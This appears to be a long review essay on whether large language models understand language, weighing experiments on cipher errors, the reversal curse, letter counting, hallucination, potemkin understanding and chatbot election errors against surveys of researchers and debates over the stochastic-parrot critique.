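| Task | What the researchers varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a shift cipher | Likelihood of the original sentence | 21% | 11% |

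This is the best experimental support for the parrot description. The sentence about the apocalypse is fluent and plausible but unrelated to the task, and anyone who understood how to undo a shift of 13 could also undo a shift of 12. However, likelihood can't explain all of GPT-4's results. A system that only produced likely sentences would almost never decode an unlikely one, yet GPT-4 decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences and put 53% of the unlikely word sequences in the right order.

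Trick questions that change one detail of a familiar riddle exploit the same tendency, because the familiar answer is still the likely one. People make this mistake too. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that these people don't understand the story. But they usually see the mistake as soon as someone points it out, so a fair test of a model would include a second chance.

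McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% when the answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely, the latter close to GPT-4's 51% on likely answers. It performed almost perfectly on some rare tasks, scoring 99.9% at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", it still did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. It also tended to use more tokens to reach unlikely answers.

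Training on reasoning therefore reduced the dependence on likelihood without removing it. GPT-4 and o1 are long out of date, so these experiments are better evidence of where the tendency comes from than of how strong it is in models of late 2026.

### Facts learned in one direction

The order of words in the training text can matter as much as their frequency. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. They then asked it questions such as "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description before the name, but never when they had put the name first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

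The problem also appeared with real facts, though in a weaker form. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the second figure, but Meta's Llama base models had the same weakness without any such training.

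Berglund and his colleagues suggest an explanation. When a network learns to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", the training step adjusts what it stores about Tom Cruise but does not reward it for also adjusting what it stores about Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

This failure to reverse statements is unlike ordinary human learning. People are slower to recite the alphabet backwards, but someone told who composed a piece of music can normally name the composer later, whether the sentence mentioned the composer or the piece first. The result is good evidence that training on a sentence doesn't give a model the kind of belief a person would get from reading it. But models easily reverse such statements when they appear in the prompt, so the result is poor evidence that models fail to grasp what "is" means.

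The reversal curse also gives little support to the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on one version of the test, while Llama scored 0%. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Neither the gap-filling nor the fine-tuning gave the models any contact with the people the text describes. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, likewise improved results by training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact. They say the problem persists in large models because most facts are rare, so even the whole web may contain them in only one order.

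### Counting letters through tokens

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in the word DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but the model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. Other chatbots did no better, and some answers were as high as 7.

The error comes largely from how the word is fed to the network. A program first splits the word into tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The number for EEP does not indicate that the token has two Es and a P. The network can answer correctly only if it has learned from other text how each token is spelled, and then combines those spellings without writing them down.

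DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, counts letters reliably. It first writes the word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter a separate token, and then checks them one by one. How often a number appears in text also affects miscounting somewhat. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29, and 30 is more common in text than 29. A model without direct access to the letters has to estimate the count, and its estimates tend toward common numbers.

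Miscounted letters are odd evidence for the critics' argument that models learn form but not meaning, because the number of Ds in a word is a fact about its form. A system that had mastered written form would count the Ds in "DeepSeek" correctly even if it had no idea what DeepSeek was. McCoy and colleagues compare the quirks of language models with the blind spot in human vision, which exists because the optic nerve leaves the eye through a patch of retina without light-sensitive cells. The blind spot is informative about how the eye is built, but nobody takes it as evidence that people can't see.

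### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with the text-prediction stage. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a judge of them, if we count a statement as valid when its probability is above a certain threshold. Suppose someone gives this judge a mixture of true and false statements, half of each, and it misjudges a share m of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the text the model writes is at least

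2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. For a birthday that never appears in the training text, the judge can do little better than toss a coin, so m is close to 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and text prediction keeps δ small. If the model states such birthdays at all, nearly all of them will therefore be wrong.

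By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a good estimate of how often facts missing from it will come up.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.9 ×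 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as "I don't know", so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

The paper's authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call on the designers of public tests to change them. But developers choose the rewards they use in training, and could penalize wrong answers without waiting for the tests to change.

Bender's view that nothing in the process aims at truth fits part of this account, since text prediction and exam-style grading both favour a plausible date over no answer. But the proof does not depend on predicting one token at a time, and it would apply to any learner that matched its training text closely, whatever that learner understood. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams, and a student who makes up the date of a battle usually knows what a battle is. The model answered when it had been told not to guess,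 which may be a fault in what it reports rather than in what it represents, because earlier studies found that models' internal activity carries information about whether an answer is likely to be right.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Misusing a concept, unlike inventing a birthday, seems to show a gap in understanding rather than knowledge. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce new examples and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly answered that its own words did not rhyme.

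After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples they were asked to judge, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because it uses a scale where random guessing scores 100%.

Mancoridis and colleagues use these failures to question whether exams are good tests of models. An exam for people can be short because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake. The paper defines a "keystone" as a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets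 the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

This is a strong objection to inferring understanding from exam results, but it also weakens the inference from failure to a lack of understanding. If models misunderstand in ways people don't, a mistake that would prove ignorance in a person may have another cause in a model. Mistakes with rhyme are a likely example, since tokens carry even less information about sound than about spelling.

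The study also did not measure how often people who can define a concept misuse it. It gives examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, and many are convincing, but plenty of students can recite the rules of a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one.

In a further test, each model produced an example of a concept and later, in a separate conversation, judged that example. GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64 on a scale where 1 means no better than chance, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, as many as any model tested, so reasoning had improved its consistency much more than its accuracy. Both reasoning models date from January 2025, so the results can't show whether their successors still have the problem.

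### Wrong answers about voting

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools covering 63 close races in the US midterm elections. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

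McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson objected that part of the research had used the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had internally compared Claude's answers through the interface and on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment meant to draw out a particular response, apparently NPR's separate attempt to get chatbots to recommend candidates.

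Meta and Google raised similar objections about developer interfaces after an earlier test, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95%, respectively, of its own test questions about the midterms, but these figures don't measure how often the models answered correctly. If the developer interface had left out web search, Claude would have had to answer from memory. That could explain outdated deadlines, but it would not easily explain why the website did no better.

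Other counts are higher, partly because they measure different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. Error rates also do not always fall over time. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026).

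These figures support the critics' practical advice not to rely on chatbots for such information, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack understanding. A registration deadline is an arbitrary fact that nobody can work out by understanding elections better, and an experienced poll worker with last year's leaflet would get it wrong too. A lack of understanding also can't explain why Claude's error rate on these questions is three times ChatGPT's, because the critics hold that all these systems lack it.

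### Weighing failures against successes

A single failure can reasonably count for more than a single success. Suppose a system that understood would get a certain kind of question wrong 1% of the time, and one that didn't understand would get it wrong 50% of the time. One wrong answer then multiplies the odds against understanding by 0.50/0.01, or 50, while one right answer multiplies the odds in favour by only 0.99/0.50, or about 2. But six right answers on independent questions multiply the odds in favour by about 60, enough to outweigh the failure.

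Nobody can consistently count a language model's failures as evidence against understanding and ignore its successes. If a system without understanding would succeed just as often as one with it, then it would also fail just as often, and neither result would be evidence. The critics come close to this mistake, because they cited BERT's and GPT-2's failures as evidence against understanding, but Bender has since said that correct output is correct "just by chance" and suggested that testers read reasoning into successful results. Anyone who holds that language models lack understanding however good their text is can use errors only to illustrate that view, not as evidence for it.

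It is reasonable to discount a success when researchers find that it came from an accidental clue, as they did with BERT's high score. The same is true of a failure when researchers trace it to a cause such as the way text is split into tokens. The critics' opponents can be just as selective if they blame every failure on a badly written prompt and credit the model with every success.

Many of the best-known errors of language models occur in operations on form, such as counting letters, reversing word sequences and undoing ciphers. If the models had mastered form and lacked only meaning, their errors should cluster instead on tasks that depend on meaning. The errors do show that the models' competence is uneven and unreliable, and the cipher results show that some of it depended on how common the answer was in ordinary text. A general absence of understanding would not explain why GPT-4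 could decode a sentence with one cipher shift but not with another, or why R1 can count the letters that V3 could not.

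## Surveys of researchers and public changes of mind

Researchers who know these errors and successes well still disagree about whether language models understand. A survey can show how common the critics' view is among specialists if its questions are about that view, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that put 32 disputed statements to people who work in natural language processing (NLP), the field of getting computers to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. The published results cover only active researchers, defined as those who had co-written at least two Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) papers in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the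 survey, 327 met that definition, about 5% of all the researchers who did.

Of the survey respondents who took a side, 51% agreed at least weakly that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

Agreeing with the statement comes close to rejecting the learning claim, which Bender and Koller apply to any amount of text. But "non-trivial" is a low bar, so someone who thinks text teaches an incomplete reflection of meaning could agree and still accept most of the critics' case. The statement is also about some possible model, not GPT-3 or any other model that existed in 2022. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Two people could therefore agree on what a model can do and how it works but still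 give opposite answers.

Respondents also considered the same claim about a model with access to other data, such as images or sensor readings, and 67% agreed. So at least about 16% thought that text alone was not enough but that text with something added could be, which is roughly the position of the octopus paper. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could in principle measure a model's understanding, so some respondents must believe that a model could learn things from text that no written test would reveal.

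The sample over-represented the United States, where 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members were based. Of the American respondents, 61% agreed with the statement about text-only models, compared with 31% of Europeans. If the sample had matched the ACL's share of Americans, with no other changes, overall agreement would have been about 45%. Men also agreed more often than women, by 58% to 37%, but the sample's gender balance was roughly that of the field. The overall result is better read as "about half" than as a narrow majority.

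Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. The average guess for the statement about text-only models was 49%, almost exactly right. But respondents greatly overestimated belief in scale. They guessed that 47% would agree that larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and only 17% did. Critics of scale who felt outnumbered therefore had more support than they thought. However, doubting that scale would solve everything did not require accepting the learning claim, since at least a third of respondents rejected the statement about scale and still thought a text-only model could understand.

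Other writers have since misstated what the 51% agreed to. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) quotes the statement accurately, but then describes half the field as willing to attribute understanding to large language models and the other half as blaming the Eliza effect, people's tendency to see a mind in a program that talks. Respondents had judged what some model could do, and the survey didn't ask about the Eliza effect.

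### Later surveys with different questions

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers in fields from NLP to neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). They listed 13 criteria of intelligence and asked which ones current systems such as ChatGPT lacked. Only 36% said the systems lacked language understanding. Højer and colleagues call this surprising and see it as a change from the even split in 2022.

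Opinion may well have moved, but these two figures can't show it. Respondents in 2022 judged a hypothetical model trained only on text, while those in the later survey judged actual chatbots, which had been through post-training. An unticked box is also weak evidence of what someone believes. In the same list, 47% left embodiment unticked, although ChatGPT has no body. The 64% who left understanding unticked may include many people who had no firm view or ticked boxes in a hurry.

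Only 29% of the same respondents agreed that current systems are intelligent. At least a third must therefore have denied that the systems are intelligent without listing language understanding among the things the systems lack, so answers about intelligence can't be treated as answers about understanding. Among senior researchers, 77% denied that the systems are intelligent, as did about 86% of computational linguists, who share Bender's field. Most students thought the systems were intelligent. People whose goal was to build intelligent technology were also more likely to think so, perhaps because they know more about it, or because they would like it to be true. When respondents chose which items on a list of animals and machines were intelligent, chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas.

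In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) report asking 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, "Do you think that AI is capable of thinking and being conscious?" About half strongly rejected the idea. On a scale from 1 to 5, practitioners averaged 2.22 and the public 1.44, so the people who knew the technology best were less dismissive. But the question combines thinking and consciousness. Someone who believes that chatbots think but aren't conscious can't answer it accurately, and a system might understand a sentence, in two of the three senses of the word, without being conscious.

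Answers to polls about consciousness depend heavily on whether people are judging the present or what is possible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites a survey by Caviola and Saad of 67 people with relevant expertise. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030.

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, although the question covered every current approach. A respondent could also think that chatbots understand English and still doubt that they will become generally intelligent.

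The closest poll of philosophers concerns Searle's Chinese room. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One item in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* reads "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% chose the first answer and 18% the second. Searle's argument applies to any system that manipulates symbols by rules, whether or not its training included photographs, so philosophers who accept it go further than Bender and Koller. Others who chose "doesn't understand" may have been thinking only of the man in the room, because the question doesn't specify whether it is about him or the whole room.

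| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourget and Chalmers, 2020 | Philosophers | Whether the Chinese room understands | 67% no, 18% yes |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 NLP researchers | Whether some text-only model could understand language | 51% yes |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | The same | Whether some multimodal model could | 67% yes |
| Højer and colleagues, 2024–25 | 303 researchers in several fields | What current systems lack | 36% ticked language understanding |
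| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 participants | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce general intelligence | 76% thought it unlikely |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | 76 practitioners | Whether AI can think and be conscious | About half strongly said no |

No two surveys in the table share a question, so their percentages can't show a trend. To find out whether opinion has changed since 2022, someone would have to put the 2022 statement to similar researchers again.

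Both sides are still publishing. *Large language models have learned to use language* is one of a set of commentaries on an article in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, and another commentary in the set denies that the models are about natural language at all. The first describes an experiment in which people rated how meaningful they found sentences by GPT-5 and by other people, and the ratings did not differ significantly. This result won't persuade anyone who accepts the 2021 paper's argument that readers supply the meaning themselves. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a review of the philosophical literature, traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If that is right, better test scores alone won't end the disputes.

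### A field that took sides

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history published that April. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University called the arguments that followed the octopus paper "understanding wars". Sam Bowman, a co-author of the 2022 survey who now works at Anthropic, remembered the critics' message as "there's nothing to see here". Bender and Koller were less dismissive in their paper, where they wrote that they thought large models might become part of a machine that did understand.

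The parrots paper widened the split. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India welcomed some of its points and recalled that the field suddenly began to worry about the languages it had neglected. But she disliked seeing the whole field split into camps "for and against the paper", and found it so stressful that she left Twitter. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw researchers she looked up to on different sides and didn't know which to join. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, said that anyone who wanted to do lasting research had to choose a side, because the choice determined how they looked at problems.

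Several separate disputes had merged into one, which Thomas McCoy of Yale remembered as the question "Are you pro- or anti-LLM?" Some researchers objected that experiments on GPT-3 were not reproducible science, because the company that owned it charged for access and did not release its code. Someone could share that objection, or the concerns about energy and bias in the parrots paper, and still think that GPT-3 understood English.

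The people who ran the surveys had views of their own. Julian Michael, first author on the 2022 survey, had written *To Dissect an Octopus*, and told Quanta Magazine that between the lines of that essay, "I am eviscerating". Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen, who co-authored the later survey with Højer, leans toward the opposite view. Even so, neither survey's main result on understanding looks like wishful thinking, since Michael's showed an even split and Rogers and her colleagues were surprised by theirs.

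### Expectations that GPT-3 overturned

A professor who has held the same opinion for ten years rarely makes the news, so people who change their minds in public are not a representative sample of their profession. Their reasons for changing are still worth examining.

In 2020 Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, set out to show his research group that GPT-3 had only memorised its impressive answers. He planned to give it logic questions that it would fail. After several attempts, he recalled in 2025, he had to tell the group, "this is definitely much more than a party trick". The result is better evidence than a demonstration by an enthusiast because he had expected the opposite. It changed his mind about what GPT-3 could do, but a year later he and his co-authors still thought it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language.

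Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania also judged GPT-3 by its performance, trying it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he described the experience as a "career-existential crisis".

Ray Mooney of the University of Texas separated performance from understanding most clearly, giving up something like the performance claim but keeping his theory of language. In 2017 he was unimpressed by the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. In 2025 he still believed that it was "not conceptually the right model for how to process language", but he said he had not realised that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things if trained on enough data.

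All three were describing events from years earlier, and people tend to remember such events as neater than they were. Christiane Fellbaum's story also shows how a first impression can mislead. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a Princeton student showed her a paper with her name on it and asked questions about it. She leafed through it, thought it looked like her work, and then learned that ChatGPT had written it. "He totally fooled me," she said. She had only skimmed the paper, so the episode is evidence of how well ChatGPT could imitate her style. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned about this kind of mistake.

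### Hofstadter and Hinton

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a prominent critic of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a mid-2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that progress had been "so unexpected that it has caught me off guard" and that the human mind now seemed less impenetrably complex to him than it had when he wrote his books. The change may have been less sudden than it looked, since *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reports that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

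Hofstadter gave the pace of progress as his reason for changing his mind. That is a good reason to drop a prediction that progress would be slow, but it doesn't show what is going on inside a model. He also kept some of his objections. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities on it. The octopus argument starts from the same lack of experience, but Hofstadter's conclusion is about trust, and one can accept it whether or not the systems understand.

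Geoffrey Hinton's public change of mind in 2023 is even less relevant to whether language models understand, because it was about how dangerous the technology was. In the University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he explains why, after a lifetime of developing neural networks, he was "sounding the alarm" about them. His reasons included the possibility that digital intelligence has an advantage over human intelligence. He disagrees with the critics about understanding, since he has said that predicting the next word requires understanding the sentence, but that remark doesn't show that he once agreed with them.

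### Researchers who stayed sceptical or turned to limits

Rogers told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that she was not worried about the future of her field, because "I don't think we've actually solved the problem". When GPT-3 appeared, she had considered building another benchmark but then stopped seeing the point. She said that whether GPT-3 could continue a given string of characters was a fact about a company's product, and that finding it out was "product testing for free". This is a strong objection to drawing general conclusions from a system whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect. It applies equally to using the product's failures to show that language models in general don't understand.

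Yejin Choi of Stanford moved closer to the critics, but for different reasons. She had found GPT-3 exciting because about two thirds of the commonsense knowledge she got out of it was good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to useless. In late 2023 she published results showing that the latest GPT models, which had seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it when the numbers had three or four digits. Some colleagues who did no experiments themselves reacted, she said, "almost as if I'd hurt their baby", and asked whether she had done hers correctly.

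Choi made the limits of language models her main subject in 2024 and found herself becoming "the negative naysayer". A better model could overturn her evidence, because it came from measuring where models failed rather than from an a priori argument about what text contains. She thought work on these limits was important but didn't want it to be all she did, and by 2025 she was thinking about other problems.

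## Whether the move from performance to understanding is principled

Unlike Choi's doubts, Bender's denial that language models understand has not depended on measuring where the models fail. Some of the predictions she and Koller made in 2020, including the one about sums, turned out to be wrong, but her denial is as firm as before. Opponents suspect that the critics have fallen back on a claim that no model's performance could refute.

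*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this accusation. It separates seven claims that people express by calling models stochastic parrots, including that models only record which words follow which, that they cannot revise their beliefs, that they have no goals, and that nobody can hold them accountable for what they write. The essay considers some of these claims refuted and others impossible to settle with evidence. It objects that a critic who loses the argument over one claim "can shift to another without acknowledging the move", though not necessarily on purpose.

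That is a fair complaint about a group of people who share a slogan, but it doesn't show that any one of them has changed position. If one critic said in 2021 that models were tables of word frequencies, and another says in 2026 that models can't be held accountable, neither has changed their view. A reader commented under the essay that the list also leaves out the link between words and things, the subject of the octopus argument.

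The learning claim was already in the abstract of the 2020 paper, so the simplest version of the charge, that the critics first argued about performance and turned to understanding when models improved, is false. Opponents can still say that the critics dropped the performance claim without acknowledging that they had, and kept everything else.

Bender's summaries of the octopus story give this some support. In 2020 she and Koller wrote that a text-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In slides from November 2023, Bender still wrote that O "did not learn to communicate successfully", and said this was because he had not learned meaning. In slides for two later lectures, Bender (2025) and Bender (2026), she concludes only that "all that is learned is patterns in form" and no longer mentions the failure. This is weak evidence of a change of mind, since a one-line summary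 has to leave most things out.

### When a theory may outlive its predictions

Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists may often keep a theory after one of its predictions fails, because the prediction also depends on background assumptions, and one of those may be wrong instead. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist.

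Le Verrier made the same kind of repair both times. Lakatos judged a repaired theory by whether it predicted something new that proved correct. He also allowed scientists to stick with a theory that was doing badly, as long as they did not deny its record.

By these standards, the critics' shift from performance to understanding would be principled if it met three conditions. Before the predictions failed, the critics should have already stated the claim they later kept, and on independent grounds. That claim should still rule something out. And the critics should have admitted what went wrong.

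In the octopus argument, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail in some conversations. They based this prediction on their claim that such a system cannot learn meaning, and on the assumption that some conversations succeed only if the speaker can connect words to the world. If a text-only system passes every test, they can give up that assumption and still hold that the system has learned no meaning.

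### What the critics had said before models improved

The critics have a strong case that their position came before the results. They based their claim that meaning can't be learned from form alone on a definition of meaning and on research about children, not on GPT-2's mistakes. They also said in advance that good translation would not count as understanding. In the conference chat, Bender said that fooling A, the person the octopus writes to in their thought experiment, wasn't really the point.

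At least one contemporary read the paper this way. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, written the same month, Michael concluded that learning meaning "may not be about what the model does after all", but about how the model does it. He reached this reading even though he thought the octopus test was nearly useless as a test. So a reader could find the claim about process in the paper before most people had used GPT-3.

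The distinction between competence and understanding is much older than language models, so the critics didn't invent it to explain away GPT-3's results. Anyone who accepts Block's example of a machine with a stored reply for every conversation has to allow that a system could converse perfectly and understand nothing.

But in their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller also used a lack of understanding to explain poor performance. In an appendix, they write that GPT-2 gave bad advice about the bear "because GPT-2 does not know the meaning of the generated sentences". If missing meaning explains that failure, then when another model succeeds at the same task, either it has learned some meaning or the task never required it. Bender and Koller had already prepared the second explanation for translation, but they had committed themselves to the view that the bear and the sum do require meaning. They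 could reclassify those tasks now, but unless they also named tasks that do require meaning, the change would be more like an ad hoc fix than a testable revision.

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges gives an example of a success that ought to count. Microsoft's researchers asked an early version of GPT-4, which had supposedly received only text, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows of three, laying the laptop on the eggs, standing the bottle on the laptop and putting the nail on the bottle cap. This is similar to the problem of building a coconut catapult, which Bender and Koller had written that a network's internal states would not enable anyone to do. The example is limited because it is one selected answer and the model may have had some post-training. But sensible advice about eggs is still some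 evidence that GPT-4 grasped meaning, if advice to punch the bear was evidence that GPT-2 did not.

Block's machine doesn't remove this difficulty. It shows that success can't prove understanding, but success could still be evidence of it. His example works because the reader knows that the machine has stored every answer. When nobody could have stored the answers, as with random sums or unpublished physics problems, storage can't explain the success, so the success is stronger evidence of understanding.

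### Is the position unfalsifiable?

Gyges argues that the learning claim is empty because it follows from how Bender and Koller define meaning, so no observation could count against it.

Gyges overlooks that the argument also needs the premise that text carries too little signal, which could be false. The learning claim implies, for example, that a network trained on code without the programs' outputs would do no better than chance at predicting what new programs print. The claim is therefore more open to refutation than Gyges allows, and to that extent more respectable.

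The description claim is harder to assess. Its defenders can say that a description need not be a prediction. For example, the voice that announces trains at a station is a recording, however accurate the announcements are. Knowing this is also useful to passengers, because a recording can't answer their questions.

Knowing how a language model works could be useful in the same way. Michael points out that GPT-3's training text contained encyclopedia entries, common beliefs, what American schools teach and what newspapers report. These mostly agree with the facts, but sometimes contradict them and one another. He sees no reason to think that a model gives the facts special status. A user who knows this will take more care on subjects where popular belief is wrong. Mawhorter, at Wellesley College, imagines a cybernetic parrot that can have a real conversation about food, since it and its owner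 both know what food is. It can talk far more convincingly about investments, but he questions whether that conversation is real. Its owner would have reason to hesitate before taking the parrot's financial advice, even if it had been good so far.

These are the critics' best arguments, but each description is useful because it rules out some outputs. If the station voice answered a question about a missed connection, passengers would conclude that it was not a recording. If a model reliably corrected popular errors, Michael's warning would no longer be convincing. A description that fit every possible output would not help users in this way.

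The difference depends on how much of the 2021 definition the critics want to keep. Part of it is that a model produces text from probabilities. For any text of n tokens,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

This is a rule of probability, and it holds for any source of text, including a person at a keyboard. We therefore can't tell how good a system's text will be, or which mistakes to expect, from the fact that it draws each token from a probability distribution. That depends on what determines the probabilities. Describing the system as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data, without any model of the world, is much more informative, but the experiments on Othello-GPT and Claude count against that part of the description.

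Evidence can therefore count against the phrase "stochastic parrot" even if, as Bender replies, it is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. Gyges, in turn, can't consistently claim both that the description rules nothing out and that evidence has falsified it.

The denial of intent can be held more consistently. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* grants that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from words that no one intended. Test scores can't count against this view, because it predicts nothing about them. But it also gives no reason to distrust what a model writes. Someone who accepts that meaningless text can be a source of knowledge can't ignore a chatbot's medical advice just because it is meaningless, and would need to know how often the advice is wrong.

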